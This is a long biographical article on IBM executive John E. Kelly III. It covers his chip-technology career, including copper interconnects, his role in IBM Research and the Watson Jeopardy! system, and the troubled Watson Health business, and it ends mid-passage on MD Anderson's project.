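# John E. Kelly III: his career from chip research to IBM Research, Watson and Global AI

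## Physics, materials engineering and IBM's chip business, 1976 to 2007

John E. Kelly III (born 1954) is an American physicist and materials engineer who worked for IBM from 1980 to the end of 2020. He worked mostly in its chip business until July 2007, when he became director of IBM Research, the company's central laboratory organisation. There he backed Watson, the question-answering system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and he later ran the business that IBM built on it. He now chairs the board of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), a university in Troy, New York, and is chairman and chief technology officer of Global AI. He became one of the best-known corporate advocates of artificial intelligence, but he came to the subject late, after decades of getting new materials and processes into chip factories.

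Most accounts of those decades come from IBM or institutions that have honoured him or that he serves. These organisations tend to credit him with the work of large teams, so the recollections of engineers on those teams are a useful check on their accounts.

### IBM Research and the product divisions

IBM has long kept its research scientists in a separate organisation from the people who design, make and sell its products. IBM traces the arrangement to 1945, when it opened a pure-science laboratory at Columbia University whose first director chose problems for their scientific interest alone. In 1956 the company combined that laboratory and three smaller ones into an independent research division, which moved its headquarters to Yorktown Heights, north of New York City, in 1961. The division survived IBM's troubles of the early 1990s, but management steered it towards work that mattered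 to the company's future. *IBM Research* (Spector, 2003) describes a division of 3,000 employees in eight laboratories that matched its five "strategy areas" to IBM's main business units and ran joint programmes with the product laboratories.

IBM's Microelectronics Division, one of its product divisions, made chips at plants in East Fishkill, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. For most of its history it supplied IBM's own computers. It became a large seller of chips to other companies under Michael Attardo, its general manager from 1992, according to a trade notice, *Former general manager of IBM Microelectronics brings more than 30 years' experience* (1999). The Semiconductor Research and Development Center in East Fishkill was responsible for turning chip research into processes that a plant could run in volume.

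### Education and posts

Kelly grew up in Albany, New York, and studied nearby. He earned a bachelor's degree in physics from Union College in Schenectady in 1976, then a master's in physics (1978) and a doctorate in materials engineering (1980) from RPI (Union College, 2009). He joined IBM in 1980.

The Wall Street Transcript's *John Kelly III* (2001), a biography from when he headed IBM's Technology Group, has the fullest list of his early posts. The last row below is based on the Computer History Museum's *John E. Kelly III*.

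| From | Post | Part of IBM |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Technical and management jobs in chip development and manufacturing | Chip business |
| 1990 | Director | Semiconductor Research and Development Center |
| 1994 | Vice president, business process reengineering | Microelectronics Division |
| 1995 | Vice president, systems, technology and science | IBM Research |
| 1996 | Vice president, strategy, technology and operations | Microelectronics Division |
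| 1997 | Vice president, server development | Server business |
| January 1999 | General manager | Microelectronics Division |
| September 2000 | Senior vice president and group executive | Technology Group |
| After the Technology Group, to July 2007 | Senior vice president, technology and intellectual property | Corporate management |

The Technology Group developed, made and sold chips and storage products. In early 2004 IBM merged it with the server group led by William Zeitler, and he and Kelly shared responsibility for the combined group, according to Computerworld New Zealand's *IBM combines divisions improve products* (2004). Kelly held that job until September 2004, according to the IT History Society.

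Biographical accounts differ on who founded the Semiconductor Research and Development Center and when. The IEEE (2014), the professional society of electrical engineers, says Kelly founded it in 1996. The IT History Society repeats that claim but also says he directed the Center from 1990, and both dates can't be right if the Center was founded only once. The Center was probably reorganised in 1996, since the IEEE links the founding to Kelly's merger of IBM's separate research and development groups. The 2001 biography is the closest in time to the events, and 1990 is the safer date for the start of his directorship.

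A second, more widespread error is to call Kelly director of IBM Research before July 2007, when he took that post. Captions to archive photographs from the University at Albany (2002, 2004), the latter for an event in his honour, give him this title. Union College (2002) correctly described his job in March 2002 as developing, manufacturing and marketing chips and storage products. The IT History Society says he directed IBM Research from 2000 to 2004, but the duties it describes are those of the Technology Group. The error probably comes from applying his later, better-known title to earlier years.

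### Why chips needed copper

Both of the IEEE's award citations for Kelly list the change from aluminium to copper wiring in chips, which IBM announced on 22 September 1997. A chip's transistors sit in a layer of silicon, and several levels of fine metal wire above them carry signals between them. To send a signal, a transistor changes a wire's voltage by pushing electric charge into it. The charge has to flow through the wire's resistance, R, so the time this takes grows with RC, where C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. As chips shrink, thinner wires have more resistance and closely packed wires have more capacitance between them. Transistors meanwhile get faster, so in the 1980s engineers could foresee chips whose speed depended on the wiring.

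A better metal for the wires or a better insulator between them could reduce the delay. According to the Chip History Center's *IBM's development of copper interconnect for ICs*, IBM chose to work on the metal first because it knew the new metal would have to be copper, whereas nobody yet knew which insulator would work. Bijan Davari, one of IBM's chip technologists, gave this reason at the time.

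The resistance of a wire is R = ρL/A, where L is its length, A the area of its cross-section and ρ the resistivity of the metal. Copper has a resistivity of about 1.7 microohm-centimetres, the figure used by the IBM electrochemist Panos Andricacos, in *Copper On-Chip Interconnections*. For pure aluminium the standard value is about 2.7. Take a wire 1 millimetre long, 0.25 micrometres wide and 0.5 micrometres thick:

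- in aluminium, R is about 216 ohms;
- in copper, R is about 136 ohms, or 37 per cent less.

If the wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, a plausible value for that length, RC falls from 43 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) in aluminium to 27 in copper. If the same wire were a centimetre long, both R and C would be ten times larger, so RC would be a hundred times larger, at 4.3 nanoseconds in aluminium and 2.7 in copper. Both are longer than the 2.5-nanosecond clock cycle of a 400-megahertz processor, so designers run long connections through the much wider wires of the upper levels, where resistance is lower.

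Real wires gained slightly more than this calculation predicts, and Andricacos put the reduction in resistance at up to 45 per cent. This was because the aluminium wires of the day had layers of titanium above and below, which reacted with the aluminium during heating to form a compound with about thirteen times aluminium's resistivity. Copper wires also lasted longer. A dense current pushes metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens. In a test at 295°C, copper wires survived more than 100 times as long as aluminium ones.

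### How IBM kept copper away from silicon

Engineers had known copper's advantages for decades but avoided it because its atoms can ruin transistors. The atoms move easily through the insulator around the wires and into the silicon below, where they disturb the flow of charge. A few stray atoms could also contaminate the machines in a factory that was still making aluminium chips. "Copper was considered to be a killer of semiconductor devices," recalled Lubomyr Romankiw, an IBM specialist quoted in IBM's *Copper interconnects*.

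There was a second obstacle. Manufacturers made aluminium wires by coating a whole wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips, and then etching away the metal they did not want. They had no comparable way to etch copper. IBM's engineers therefore reversed the order and shaped the insulator first:

1. They etched trenches for the wires, and holes down to the wiring below, into a layer of silicon dioxide, which is a form of glass.
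2. They lined the trenches and holes with a thin barrier of a stable material that stops copper atoms from escaping.
3. They laid a thin conducting "seed" layer over the barrier and used an electric current to plate copper onto it from a liquid bath.
4. They polished the surface flat, which removed the surplus copper and left metal only in the trenches and holes.

The method is called damascene, after the metal inlay of old Damascus. In the "dual" version, a single fill forms both the wires and the vertical connections beneath them, which lowers the cost by saving a round of depositing and polishing.

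Plating had seemed an unlikely choice because a narrow trench can close at the top before it is full, trapping a void. By 1990, Andricacos and his colleagues had found that certain additives in the plating bath prevented this. The additives slow copper growth, and more of them reach the upper walls of a trench than the bottom, so the trench fills from the bottom up. IBM had already plated copper in its chip packaging work, while most competitors were trying to deposit copper from vapour.

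### The inventors' part and Kelly's

The project took about ten years and nearly ended halfway through. In *One big wire change from 1997 still helping chips achieve tiny scale* (2017), Dan Edelstein, who led part of the work, credits the early demonstrations to C.-K. Hu, Cyprian Uzoh, Frank Kaufman and Barbara Luther, whose 1993 paper showed that several levels of copper wiring were possible. IBM's manufacturing engineers judged their version, which used a soft plastic insulator called polyimide, impossible to produce. IBM was also short of money and was abandoning the type of transistor for which the group had first planned the wiring. Andricacos wrote that the project came close to ending in 1993 and 1994.

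The project recovered when the researchers went back to silicon dioxide and adopted the dual damascene method. The Burlington plant gave John Heidenreich, a manager at IBM Research, a list of nine obstacles, which the team called the "Nine Commandments", and six weeks to show that IBM Research could deal with them. By 1995 Edelstein's group had test results good enough for development and manufacturing to commit to the project. Qualification took two more years before the announcement.

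"We just broke through one of the fundamental walls," Kelly, then a vice president, said in The Spokesman-Review's *IBM Advances Chip Technology Replaces Aluminum With Copper*. The report placed him in the chip division, but according to the 2001 biography he moved to server development in 1997, so he may have changed jobs soon afterwards.

IBM claimed that day that copper would make processors up to 40 per cent faster and chips up to 30 per cent cheaper. In its later history of the project, the company gives lower figures, with a 15 per cent gain in speed and a forecast saving of no more than 15 per cent. The first copper PowerPC processors ran at 400 megahertz, compared with 300 for their aluminium predecessors. If the 15 per cent figure for speed is right, part of that improvement came from other changes to the chip.

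The IEEE (2010) listed copper among innovations that IBM developed "under Dr. Kelly's guidance", but its awards booklets are imprecise about who did what. The same booklet credits Davari with leading the development of copper wiring, and Kelly's own entry gives the size of a wafer IBM introduced as "300-nanometer", evidently a slip for 300 millimetres. Neither Edelstein nor Andricacos names Kelly, though Andricacos thanks the managements of IBM Research and Microelectronics for their support over ten years. IBM's history of the project does not mention Kelly either.

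His posts suggest that he helped move copper from the laboratory to the plant, the hardest stretch of the project. He ran the Center from 1990, was at IBM Research in 1995, when the new results won over the factory side, and was back in Microelectronics in 1996, while the process was in qualification. The IEEE credits him above all with bringing together IBM's separate research and development groups so that new technology reached the market sooner. That is a substantial and believable managerial achievement. But the invention itself was the inventors' work, and their accounts contain no decision about copper that can be traced to him.

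### Sharing the cost of chip research

Each generation of chips cost more to develop than the last, and IBM had begun to share the expense with other companies before Kelly led its chip business. Tech Monitor reported that in the early 1990s IBM agreed to develop a memory chip with Siemens and Toshiba at East Fishkill because the expense had grown too large even for big manufacturers. In 2000, when Kelly was in charge of Microelectronics, the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC joined IBM and Infineon, the former Siemens chip business, in an alliance to develop two more generations of processor technology. Engineers from all three firms were to work at the Center, according to Diefendorff (2000), in *IBM, Infineon, UMC Gang Up on 0.13*.

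Samsung joined a similar alliance in March 2004, alongside Infineon and Chartered, a contract manufacturer in Singapore. The partners would develop one process together, which each could then run in its own factories. Kelly argued in the announcement Infineon published that this would give customers "consistent chip making methods and multiple sources". A company that designs chips could then move an order from one manufacturer to another without starting again. In January 2005, IBM and six partners, now including Sony, Toshiba and AMD, planned to spend $1.9 billion at East Fishkill, according to GlobeSt's *IBM led group plans nearly 3B in tech investment* (2005).

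According to the Chip History Center, IBM released its copper technology on a schedule, first to its closest research partners and last to its closest competitors, which is partly why AMD had copper early and Intel late. Sharing the technology served IBM's interest as well as the industry's, because IBM needed other firms to adopt copper. Equipment and materials stay expensive until many factories buy them, and IBM's servers contained chips from outside suppliers.

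### Albany and the agreement of 2008

New York State was the other partner. The New York State Assembly's *Speaker Silver, Gov. Paterson And Senator Bruno Announce* traces the chip research complex at the University at Albany to $5 million that the Assembly put into a centre for research on chip wiring in 1998. The complex, Albany NanoTech, grew into a site where competing companies, equipment makers, professors and students shared expensive clean rooms. The IEEE names Kelly as a co-founder of Albany NanoTech's Center for Semiconductor Research, which IBM has described as a $500 million programme that includes other leading chip companies. The public authorities, the companies, and the university under its nanotechnology chief, Alain Kaloyeros, all contributed to the complex. Kelly brought in IBM and its partners.

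IBM and the state announced a new agreement on 15 July 2008, a year after Kelly had become director of IBM Research. IBM promised to invest $1.5 billion in New York and the state added $140 million in grants, which gives the total of $1.64 billion in Morgan (2008), in *IBM and New York State Kick in $1.64 Billion for Chips*, often rounded to $1.6 billion. Lyne (2008), in *IBM's Big New York Compute*, broke down IBM's part:

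- $375 million to expand its work at Albany NanoTech, with 325 new jobs;
- $125 million for a centre for research on chip packaging elsewhere upstate, with 675 jobs;
- $1 billion to upgrade the East Fishkill plant.

Some of IBM's contribution was to be equipment and intellectual property. The talks had stalled until the new governor, David Paterson, telephoned Kelly in May. Kelly later said that the deal had needed Paterson's personal intervention, because IBM could not fall behind the industry's timetable.

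New York faced a deficit of $26.2 billion over three years, and its previous deal with IBM had been disappointing. In 2000, state and local authorities had pledged $660 million in incentives for a new plant at East Fishkill. The plant created the promised jobs, but IBM's employment across the state fell, and the company forfeited $475 million of the incentives. This time the largest share of the grants, $65 million, went towards keeping existing chip jobs at East Fishkill. The economist Kent Gardner, often a critic of such subsidies, supported the deal but pointed out that nobody outside IBM knew whether those jobs were in danger.

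Kelly made his broader argument to business people in upstate New York that September. According to Nanowerk's *IBM's investment in UAlbany Nanotechnology College part of a strategy* (2008), he said that China was producing 600,000 engineering graduates a year, more than eight times the American number, while Washington was cutting its spending on engineering and the physical sciences. Congress had passed the America COMPETES Act to support science and technology but had then failed to fund it. He offered Albany as an example of a better approach, and took the hundreds of millions of dollars that companies were investing there as proof that the model worked. The investment was good evidence that the companies found shared laboratories worth paying for, but it didn't show how much they would have spent in New York without the subsidies.

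IBM eventually separated research from manufacturing more fully than it had under the 2008 agreement. According to UC San Diego's *John Kelly Bio April 2016* (2016), Kelly led the strategy and negotiations to transfer IBM's chip manufacturing business to the chipmaker GlobalFoundries while keeping its microelectronics research.

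## Director of IBM Research and the Jeopardy! system, 2007 to 2014

On 17 July 2007, IBM announced that Paul Horn, the director of IBM Research since 1996, was leaving for New York University and that Kelly would replace him. *IBMs Paul Horn to Retire* (Ferguson, 2007) reported that Kelly remained in charge of the company's intellectual property. Under Horn, the laboratories had built Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the Blue Gene supercomputers. Kelly had worked at IBM Research for only about a year, in the mid-1990s.

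### Laboratories and patents

By 2013 Kelly was running 12 laboratories in 10 countries, with about 3,000 scientists and technical staff, according to the Computer History Museum. Argonne National Laboratory credits him with adding four of the laboratories, including IBM's first in Africa, South America and Australia. The staff had been just as large in 2003, when IBM Research had eight laboratories, so Kelly spread roughly the same number of people over more of the world, presumably to reach local scientists and customers.

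Kelly also inherited a long lead in patents. IBM received more US patents than any other company every year from 1993 to 2012, including more than 6,000 in 2012. Fourteen of those years came before Kelly became director, and CeBIT Australia's *IBM Research chief retires* (2007) lists IBM's lead in eleven of them among Horn's achievements.

A patent means that an examiner found an invention new, useful and not obvious to a specialist, whether or not it was important. The total also depends on how many inventions a company chooses to patent rather than publish or keep secret, and IBM's product divisions filed patents too. So the lead is good evidence that IBM invented things steadily and paid to protect them, but weak evidence of the quality of its laboratories' research. The income of about $1 billion a year from intellectual property is better evidence, because outsiders paid it, but it was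 only about 1 per cent of IBM's revenue, and some companies buy licences mainly to avoid lawsuits.

### The project Kelly inherited

On *Jeopardy!*, three players hear a clue phrased as a statement and race to press a buzzer. The first to buzz must reply with a question, such as "What is Egypt?", and loses the clue's value if wrong. In 2004 Charles Lickel, a manager at IBM, was at dinner when the other customers crowded round the televisions to watch Ken Jennings, on his way to winning 74 games in a row. According to Aventine's podcast episode *And the winner is…Watson!*, Lickel suggested the show as IBM's next public challenge after chess. Horn backed the idea and pressed his researchers to take it on.

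Most of them thought it impossible. David Ferrucci, who led a department working on software that analyses text, was the only one willing to try it in public, as Ferrucci (2013) recalled. In 2006 he tried IBM's existing question-answering system, PIQUANT, on 500 old clues, and it got about one in seven right. His feasibility study at the end of that year nevertheless concluded that a machine could reach the goal in three to five years. Management gave him that time in 2007 and enlarged his team to 15, according to Thompson (2010), in *What Is I.B.M.’s Watson?*

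Ferrucci described the January 2011 match as the end of almost four years of intensive work, which puts the start in early or mid-2007, probably before Kelly arrived in July. The project was going badly at the time. The team spent months adding published methods to PIQUANT with little result, and did not settle on a new design, DeepQA, until the last quarter of 2007.

### How DeepQA answered a clue

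DeepQA ran more than a hundred methods of finding an answer at once, where earlier systems relied on a few, and it learned from experience how much weight to give each. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains why a large database of facts would not have been enough. A sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different types of answer, such as "country" or "film", and the 200 most common types covered less than half the clues. Watson could look up the answer to fewer than 2 per cent of the clues.

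For each clue the software went through these steps:

1. It analysed the grammar and looked for the word that gives the type of answer. It also tried splitting the clue into parts. The journalist Stephen Baker, in *The programmer’s dilemma*, follows a clue that asked for the most northerly of four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States. The software first found the four, then compared their positions and chose North Korea.
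2. It searched its stored texts and databases for several hundred candidate answers. The right answer was among the top 250 for about 85 per cent of clues. If it was missing, no later step could recover it.
3. It applied some quick tests and kept about 100 candidates for closer study.
4. It searched again for evidence about each candidate, and more than 50 scoring programs rated what it found.
5. It merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined the scores into a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the answer was right.
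6. It pressed the buzzer only if the confidence was high enough for the state of the game.

For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", a second search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counted shared words rated Ford and Nixon about equally, because both names appear in the sentence. Another program compared the grammar of the clue and the sentence, and favoured Nixon because the answer had to be the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a tax collector in Spain in 1594, one of them ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and left Cervantes.

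The team did not set the importance of each score by hand. It ran the system on old clues with known answers and let machine learning find the weights. A standard formula for this kind of calculation is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)),

where p is the confidence, each s is a score, each w is its learned weight and b is a constant. Watson's version was more elaborate, with about eight learned models in succession and different models for different kinds of clue.

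For Watson, an accurate estimate of its confidence was almost as valuable as a right answer. Suppose a system can correctly answer 40 of 100 clues. If it attempts 50 at random, it will get about 20 right. If its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, it can choose 50 that include all 40. Confidence also helps determine when to buzz in. If p is the probability of being right on a clue worth v dollars, the average gain from answering is pv − (1 − p)v, or (2p − 1)v, which is positive only when p is above one half. Watson's actual threshold varied with the scores and the remaining clues.

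Ferrucci and colleagues measured progress by the share of clues a system chose to answer and the share of those it got right:

| System or player | Clues answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| DeepQA, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical *Jeopardy!* winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
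| Ken Jennings, 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The table overstates DeepQA's performance against the human players, because they had to win the buzzer before they could answer and the machine in these tests did not. Progress was also less smooth than it looks. A team member sorted the test clues by date and found that accuracy was about 10 per cent lower on newer ones, because the show's writers had changed their style. The team had to adapt the system to clues like those it would face on air.

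### Why Watson answered "Toronto"

Watson made its most famous mistake in the Final Jeopardy round, at the end of the first televised game. The clue, in the category US Cities, described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" The correct answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare, named for a navy pilot, and Midway.

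The error began with the analysis of the clue. Only the category mentioned cities, and the software could make little use of the second half of the clue because it left out the word "airport". The team had once used categories to exclude answers of the wrong type, which would have removed Toronto. It turned this rule off because Watson got more clues right without it, according to The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* Many categories on the show are puns, so reading them strictly caused more errors than it prevented.

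Toronto and Chicago both became candidates, and some of the evidence for Toronto was misleading. Several American towns share the name, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League, as Ferrucci pointed out in Time's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* Its main airport is named after Lester Pearson, who served in the First World War. Watson's final confidence was 14 per cent for Toronto and 11 per cent for Chicago, according to a passage by Baker quoted in Mind Matters (2019). On an ordinary $2,000 clue, buzzing at 14 per cent would lose $1,440 on average, so Watson would have stayed silent, but in Final Jeopardy every player has to answer.

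Watson had bet only $947. Ferrucci put Watson's confidence at about 30 per cent and praised the small bet as intelligent, according to eWeek's *IBM’s Watson Wins in Jeopardy, Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography*. Players bet after seeing the category but before seeing the clue, so the bet can't have reflected doubts about Toronto. The 30 per cent may have been an estimate for the category. Watson was also far ahead, and Ferrucci explained in PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011) that it bet small in that position.

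### The match of 2011

IBM recorded the match on 14 January 2011 at its Yorktown Heights laboratory, and it aired over three evenings in February. Watson's opponents were Jennings and Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest champions. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the machine ran on 90 servers in ten racks, with 2,880 processor cores. It had 16 terabytes of memory and no internet connection. Watson took about three seconds for each clue, down from two hours for an early version that ran on a single processor.

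| Player | After the first game | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $77,147 |
| Ken Jennings | $4,800 | $24,000 |
| Brad Rutter | $10,400 | $21,600 |

The second game was closer than it looks from the totals. Jennings led by about $2,000 near the end, and Watson secured the match only when it found the last Daily Double, a hidden clue that one player bets on and answers alone. Ferrucci had put Watson's chance of losing at 25 to 28 per cent.

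The buzzer helped Watson too. Watson pressed it with a mechanical thumb, a point that IBM and the show's owners had argued over for months, according to McKinsey's *Changing the game*. Once it had an answer ready, it could react to the starting signal in about eight thousandths of a second. People could match that only by guessing when the signal would come. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned that one or two games would provide little statistical evidence of how well the system answered questions. Their tests on thousands of unseen clues are much better evidence, and they also support the conclusion that by 2011 Watson could compete with the best human players.

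### The "father of Watson"

Several press reports, including CRN's *John Kelly, 'Father' Of Watson Computer, Retires From IBM*, have called Kelly the "father" of Watson. In Union College's *John Kelly III '76, physics*, he says he placed a "BIG BET in 2007" on a computer that could compete on *Jeopardy!* By then, Lickel had proposed the contest, Horn had promoted it, and Ferrucci had judged it feasible.

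Kelly's role was to keep the Jeopardy! project going. He could have stopped it with little loss in late 2007, when it had few results. Instead it grew to about 25 people. Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor hours each, for a total of about 11 million hours. This is equivalent to more than 400 processors running day and night. In 2008 IBM executives also approached the show's producer, which exposed the company to the risk of a public defeat. As director, Kelly must have approved the money, the staff and the contest, although in his 2013 account Ferrucci credits only "senior executives" and does not name him.

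In the Union College interview, Kelly describes Deep Blue as the work of one of his teams and as the first computer to beat a grandmaster. But he had left IBM Research before the 1997 match, and an earlier machine, Deep Thought, had beaten a grandmaster in 1988. According to MacSurfer's *IBM research stakes its future on cognitive computing*, he said at an IBM colloquium that he had realised in the year before the Jeopardy! match how special Watson was. This is consistent with the story of a bet in 2007, but it suggests that he became more convinced as the results improved.

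Ferrucci has a better claim than Kelly to be called the father of Watson. He took the risk that others refused, recruited the team and led the design. He also built on other people's work. *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) reports that several of Watson's strategies came from research by Boris Katz at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kelly's biographies from Argonne and UC San Diego credit his "support for Watson", which is more accurate than the press label. That support mattered because few companies would have paid for four years of research that might end in embarrassment on national television.

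### *Smart Machines* and cognitive computing

Kelly already wanted to sell the technology before it had won anything. In 2010 he told Thompson that he hoped to create "a Watson M.D." for hospitals, as well as versions for call centres, shops and banks. A system would cost several million dollars at first, but he predicted that within ten years it would run on a server a small firm could afford, and a few years later on a laptop. He was about right on the timing. By 2023 people could run question-answering programs on laptops, although these were neural language models from a different line of research.

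In October 2011, after the match, Kelly presented cognitive computing as one of four grand challenges, according to the former IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2011). The other three were nanotechnology, much faster supercomputers and the analysis of very large collections of data. Kelly then wrote a book about cognitive computing, *Smart Machines: IBM's Watson and the Era of Cognitive Computing* (2013), with Steve Hamm, a former journalist who worked for IBM.

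The book divides the history of computing into three eras. Tabulating machines counted and sorted punched cards in the early twentieth century. Programmable computers, which appeared in the 1940s, follow instructions that people write. Cognitive systems learn from data and experience, process ordinary language and give a degree of confidence with their answers. Kelly and Hamm argued that the world was producing far more data than people could analyse by writing rules in advance.

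Their other main claim was that people and machines do better together than either does alone. Machines can search and store vast amounts of information, while people contribute judgement and decide what matters. The *Jeopardy!* match did not test this claim, because it set people against a machine. Jennings drew a gloomier lesson from the match: "'Quiz show contestant' may be the first job made redundant by Watson." In a later essay, *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, Kelly replied to such worries by arguing that people had always found more valuable work as machines took over old tasks, and he saw no reason for this time to be different.

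Kelly counted a wide range of systems as cognitive. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2013), he named four uses for them: assistance, understanding, decisions and discovery. Wladawsky-Berger noted that companies had used software for assistance, such as search engines and fraud detection, for over a decade. IBM's definition at the time required natural language processing and machine learning, used to support human expertise. Neither technique was new in 2011. Watson was a program on ordinary servers, and Baker called it a feat of engineering more than of science. The change from programmable to cognitive computing was therefore a change in how software gets its behaviour, and it was more gradual than the word "era" implies.

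Critics objected to the suggestion that such a machine could think. The philosopher John Searle argued in 2011 that Watson manipulated symbols without understanding what they meant. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who had a rival system, told Thompson, "I don't think Watson really is answering questions." Wolfram argued that much human knowledge is not in texts, so a machine can't acquire it by processing them. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who presents Aventine's podcast, similarly said Watson could find the answer to a clue on cell division without knowing what a cell was.

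IBM could reply that its definition described what the systems did, without requiring them to understand anything. Ferrucci was careful on this point and called Watson "a novel approach and a powerful architecture", according to Communications of the ACM. There was some evidence that the design could do more than play *Jeopardy!*. His team adapted it in a few weeks to plainer factual questions from a US government evaluation, and its accuracy rose from about 35 per cent to more than 60. But those questions had short, checkable answers, as *Jeopardy!* clues do. When hospitals began testing the approach in 2013, it was still unclear whether it could help doctors or managers with less clearly defined problems.

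### Keeping chip research and giving up the factories

The outlook was worse for Kelly's old chip business, because a modern plant has to run at high volume to pay for its equipment and IBM's servers needed relatively few chips. In July 2014 IBM announced that it would spend $3 billion over five years on chip research, to make silicon transistors smaller and to find materials that might replace silicon. In October it agreed to transfer its chip manufacturing business, including the plants at East Fishkill and Burlington, to GlobalFoundries. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the business, and GlobalFoundries agreed to supply IBM's server processors for ten years.

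Kelly was well placed to lead the negotiations because he had run the factories before taking charge of research and intellectual property, but a decision of this size also needed the support of the chief executive, Ginni Rometty, and the board. The two announcements were consistent because IBM could share the cost of research with its partners at Albany and still needed better processors for its own computers.

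The plan left IBM dependent on another company to turn its research into products. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its most advanced process in 2018, and IBM turned to Samsung to make its next server processors. IBM sued GlobalFoundries in 2021 for breaking their agreement, and the companies settled in January 2025.

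## Watson as a business, AI ethics and retirement, 2015 to 2020

In January 2015 Ginni Rometty reorganised IBM and gave Kelly responsibility for several businesses she expected to grow as older ones shrank. Kelly became senior vice president for "solutions portfolio and research". Arvind Krishna, who had managed development and manufacturing in IBM's hardware group, succeeded him as director of IBM Research, according to IT Jungle (2015). IBM's *2015 Investor Briefing Bios* (2015) lists analytics, commerce and security software, Watson, intellectual property and IBM Research among Kelly's duties, so he apparently still oversaw the laboratories Krishna now ran.

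By April 2016 Kelly was senior vice president, Cognitive Solutions and IBM Research, according to IBM's *Dr. John E. Kelly III* (2016). IBM had launched Watson Health in April 2015 and a Watson unit for internet-connected machines later that year. By March 2017 he also oversaw versions of Watson for education, financial services and customer service, according to IBM's *Dr. John E. Kelly III* (2017).

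Kelly's responsibilities narrowed after October 2018, when Deborah DiSanzo stepped down as general manager of Watson Health and he took over as acting general manager, according to MedCity News (2018). By April 2019 he was an executive vice president responsible for intellectual property, security and privacy, outside partnerships and Watson Health, but no longer for the rest of the Watson business.

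No single executive took over all of Kelly's cognitive portfolio. David Kenny, by then senior vice president of cognitive solutions, left in December 2018 to run the ratings company Nielsen. The division's revenue had fallen 6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM loses another executive from its healthcare team*. Arvind Krishna then took charge of a combined cloud and cognitive software business, and in April 2020 he became IBM's chief executive, as Light Reading's *IBM CEO Rometty Steps Down, Cloud Boss Arvind Krishna Named New Chief* (2020) reported.

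### Why medicine was harder than a quiz

IBM's best-known medical product was Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. In September 2017 the health news site STAT published an investigation of the product, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

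IBM could train and test its *Jeopardy!* software on thousands of old clues, each with an agreed answer, but cancer treatment has no comparable set of answers. STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers prepare the system for bladder cancer. The doctors had to mark each treatment green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). They had little evidence for any option for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but they still had to choose colours. The engineers later added real cases from the hospital, which taught the system which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred but not which patients lived longer.

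Watson for Oncology differed greatly from DeepQA, which searched texts for evidence and used it to choose an answer. Its recommendations came from its training by doctors, and its search only found articles to accompany them.

Patient records caused further trouble because they are full of abbreviations, shorthand and mistakes. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, said that teaching a machine to read them was much harder than anyone had expected. She also found that no single hospital had enough patients for the system to discover better treatments. Even 10,000 people with lung cancer was not a large number, she said. If ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as particular mutations, affect how well a drug works, they divide patients into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible groups, with fewer than ten of the 10,000 patients in each on average. Comparing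 two drugs would divide each group again.

The doctors also had to keep the system up to date by hand. In nearly six years, they and IBM's engineers had covered seven types of cancer. Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, said the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had once changed within a week, and Watson could not change that fast.

Each hospital then had to adapt the product to its own practice. Taiwanese doctors often gave lower doses than American ones. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, but its doctors saw little point in teaching Watson their own methods and then asking it for advice. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, sometimes plus consulting fees, and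 linking Watson to their electronic records was expensive. At a Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering the data by hand.

Watson was most useful where specialists were scarce. In Mongolia's capital, a hospital with no cancer specialists followed its suggestions almost every time. Those suggestions reflected the advice of leading American oncologists and were probably better than what a generalist could offer alone, though the hospital's reliance on them doesn't prove they were right for its patients.

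### MD Anderson and the rates of agreement

MD Anderson's system, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to analyse the records of leukaemia and lung cancer patients, suggest care and match them with clinical trials, according to ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The hospital put the project on hold in late 2016. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported that a University of Texas audit found the hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project and avoided the university's normal purchasing rules. The project's focus had moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never took place, according to a Forbes report summarised by Best Practice AI.

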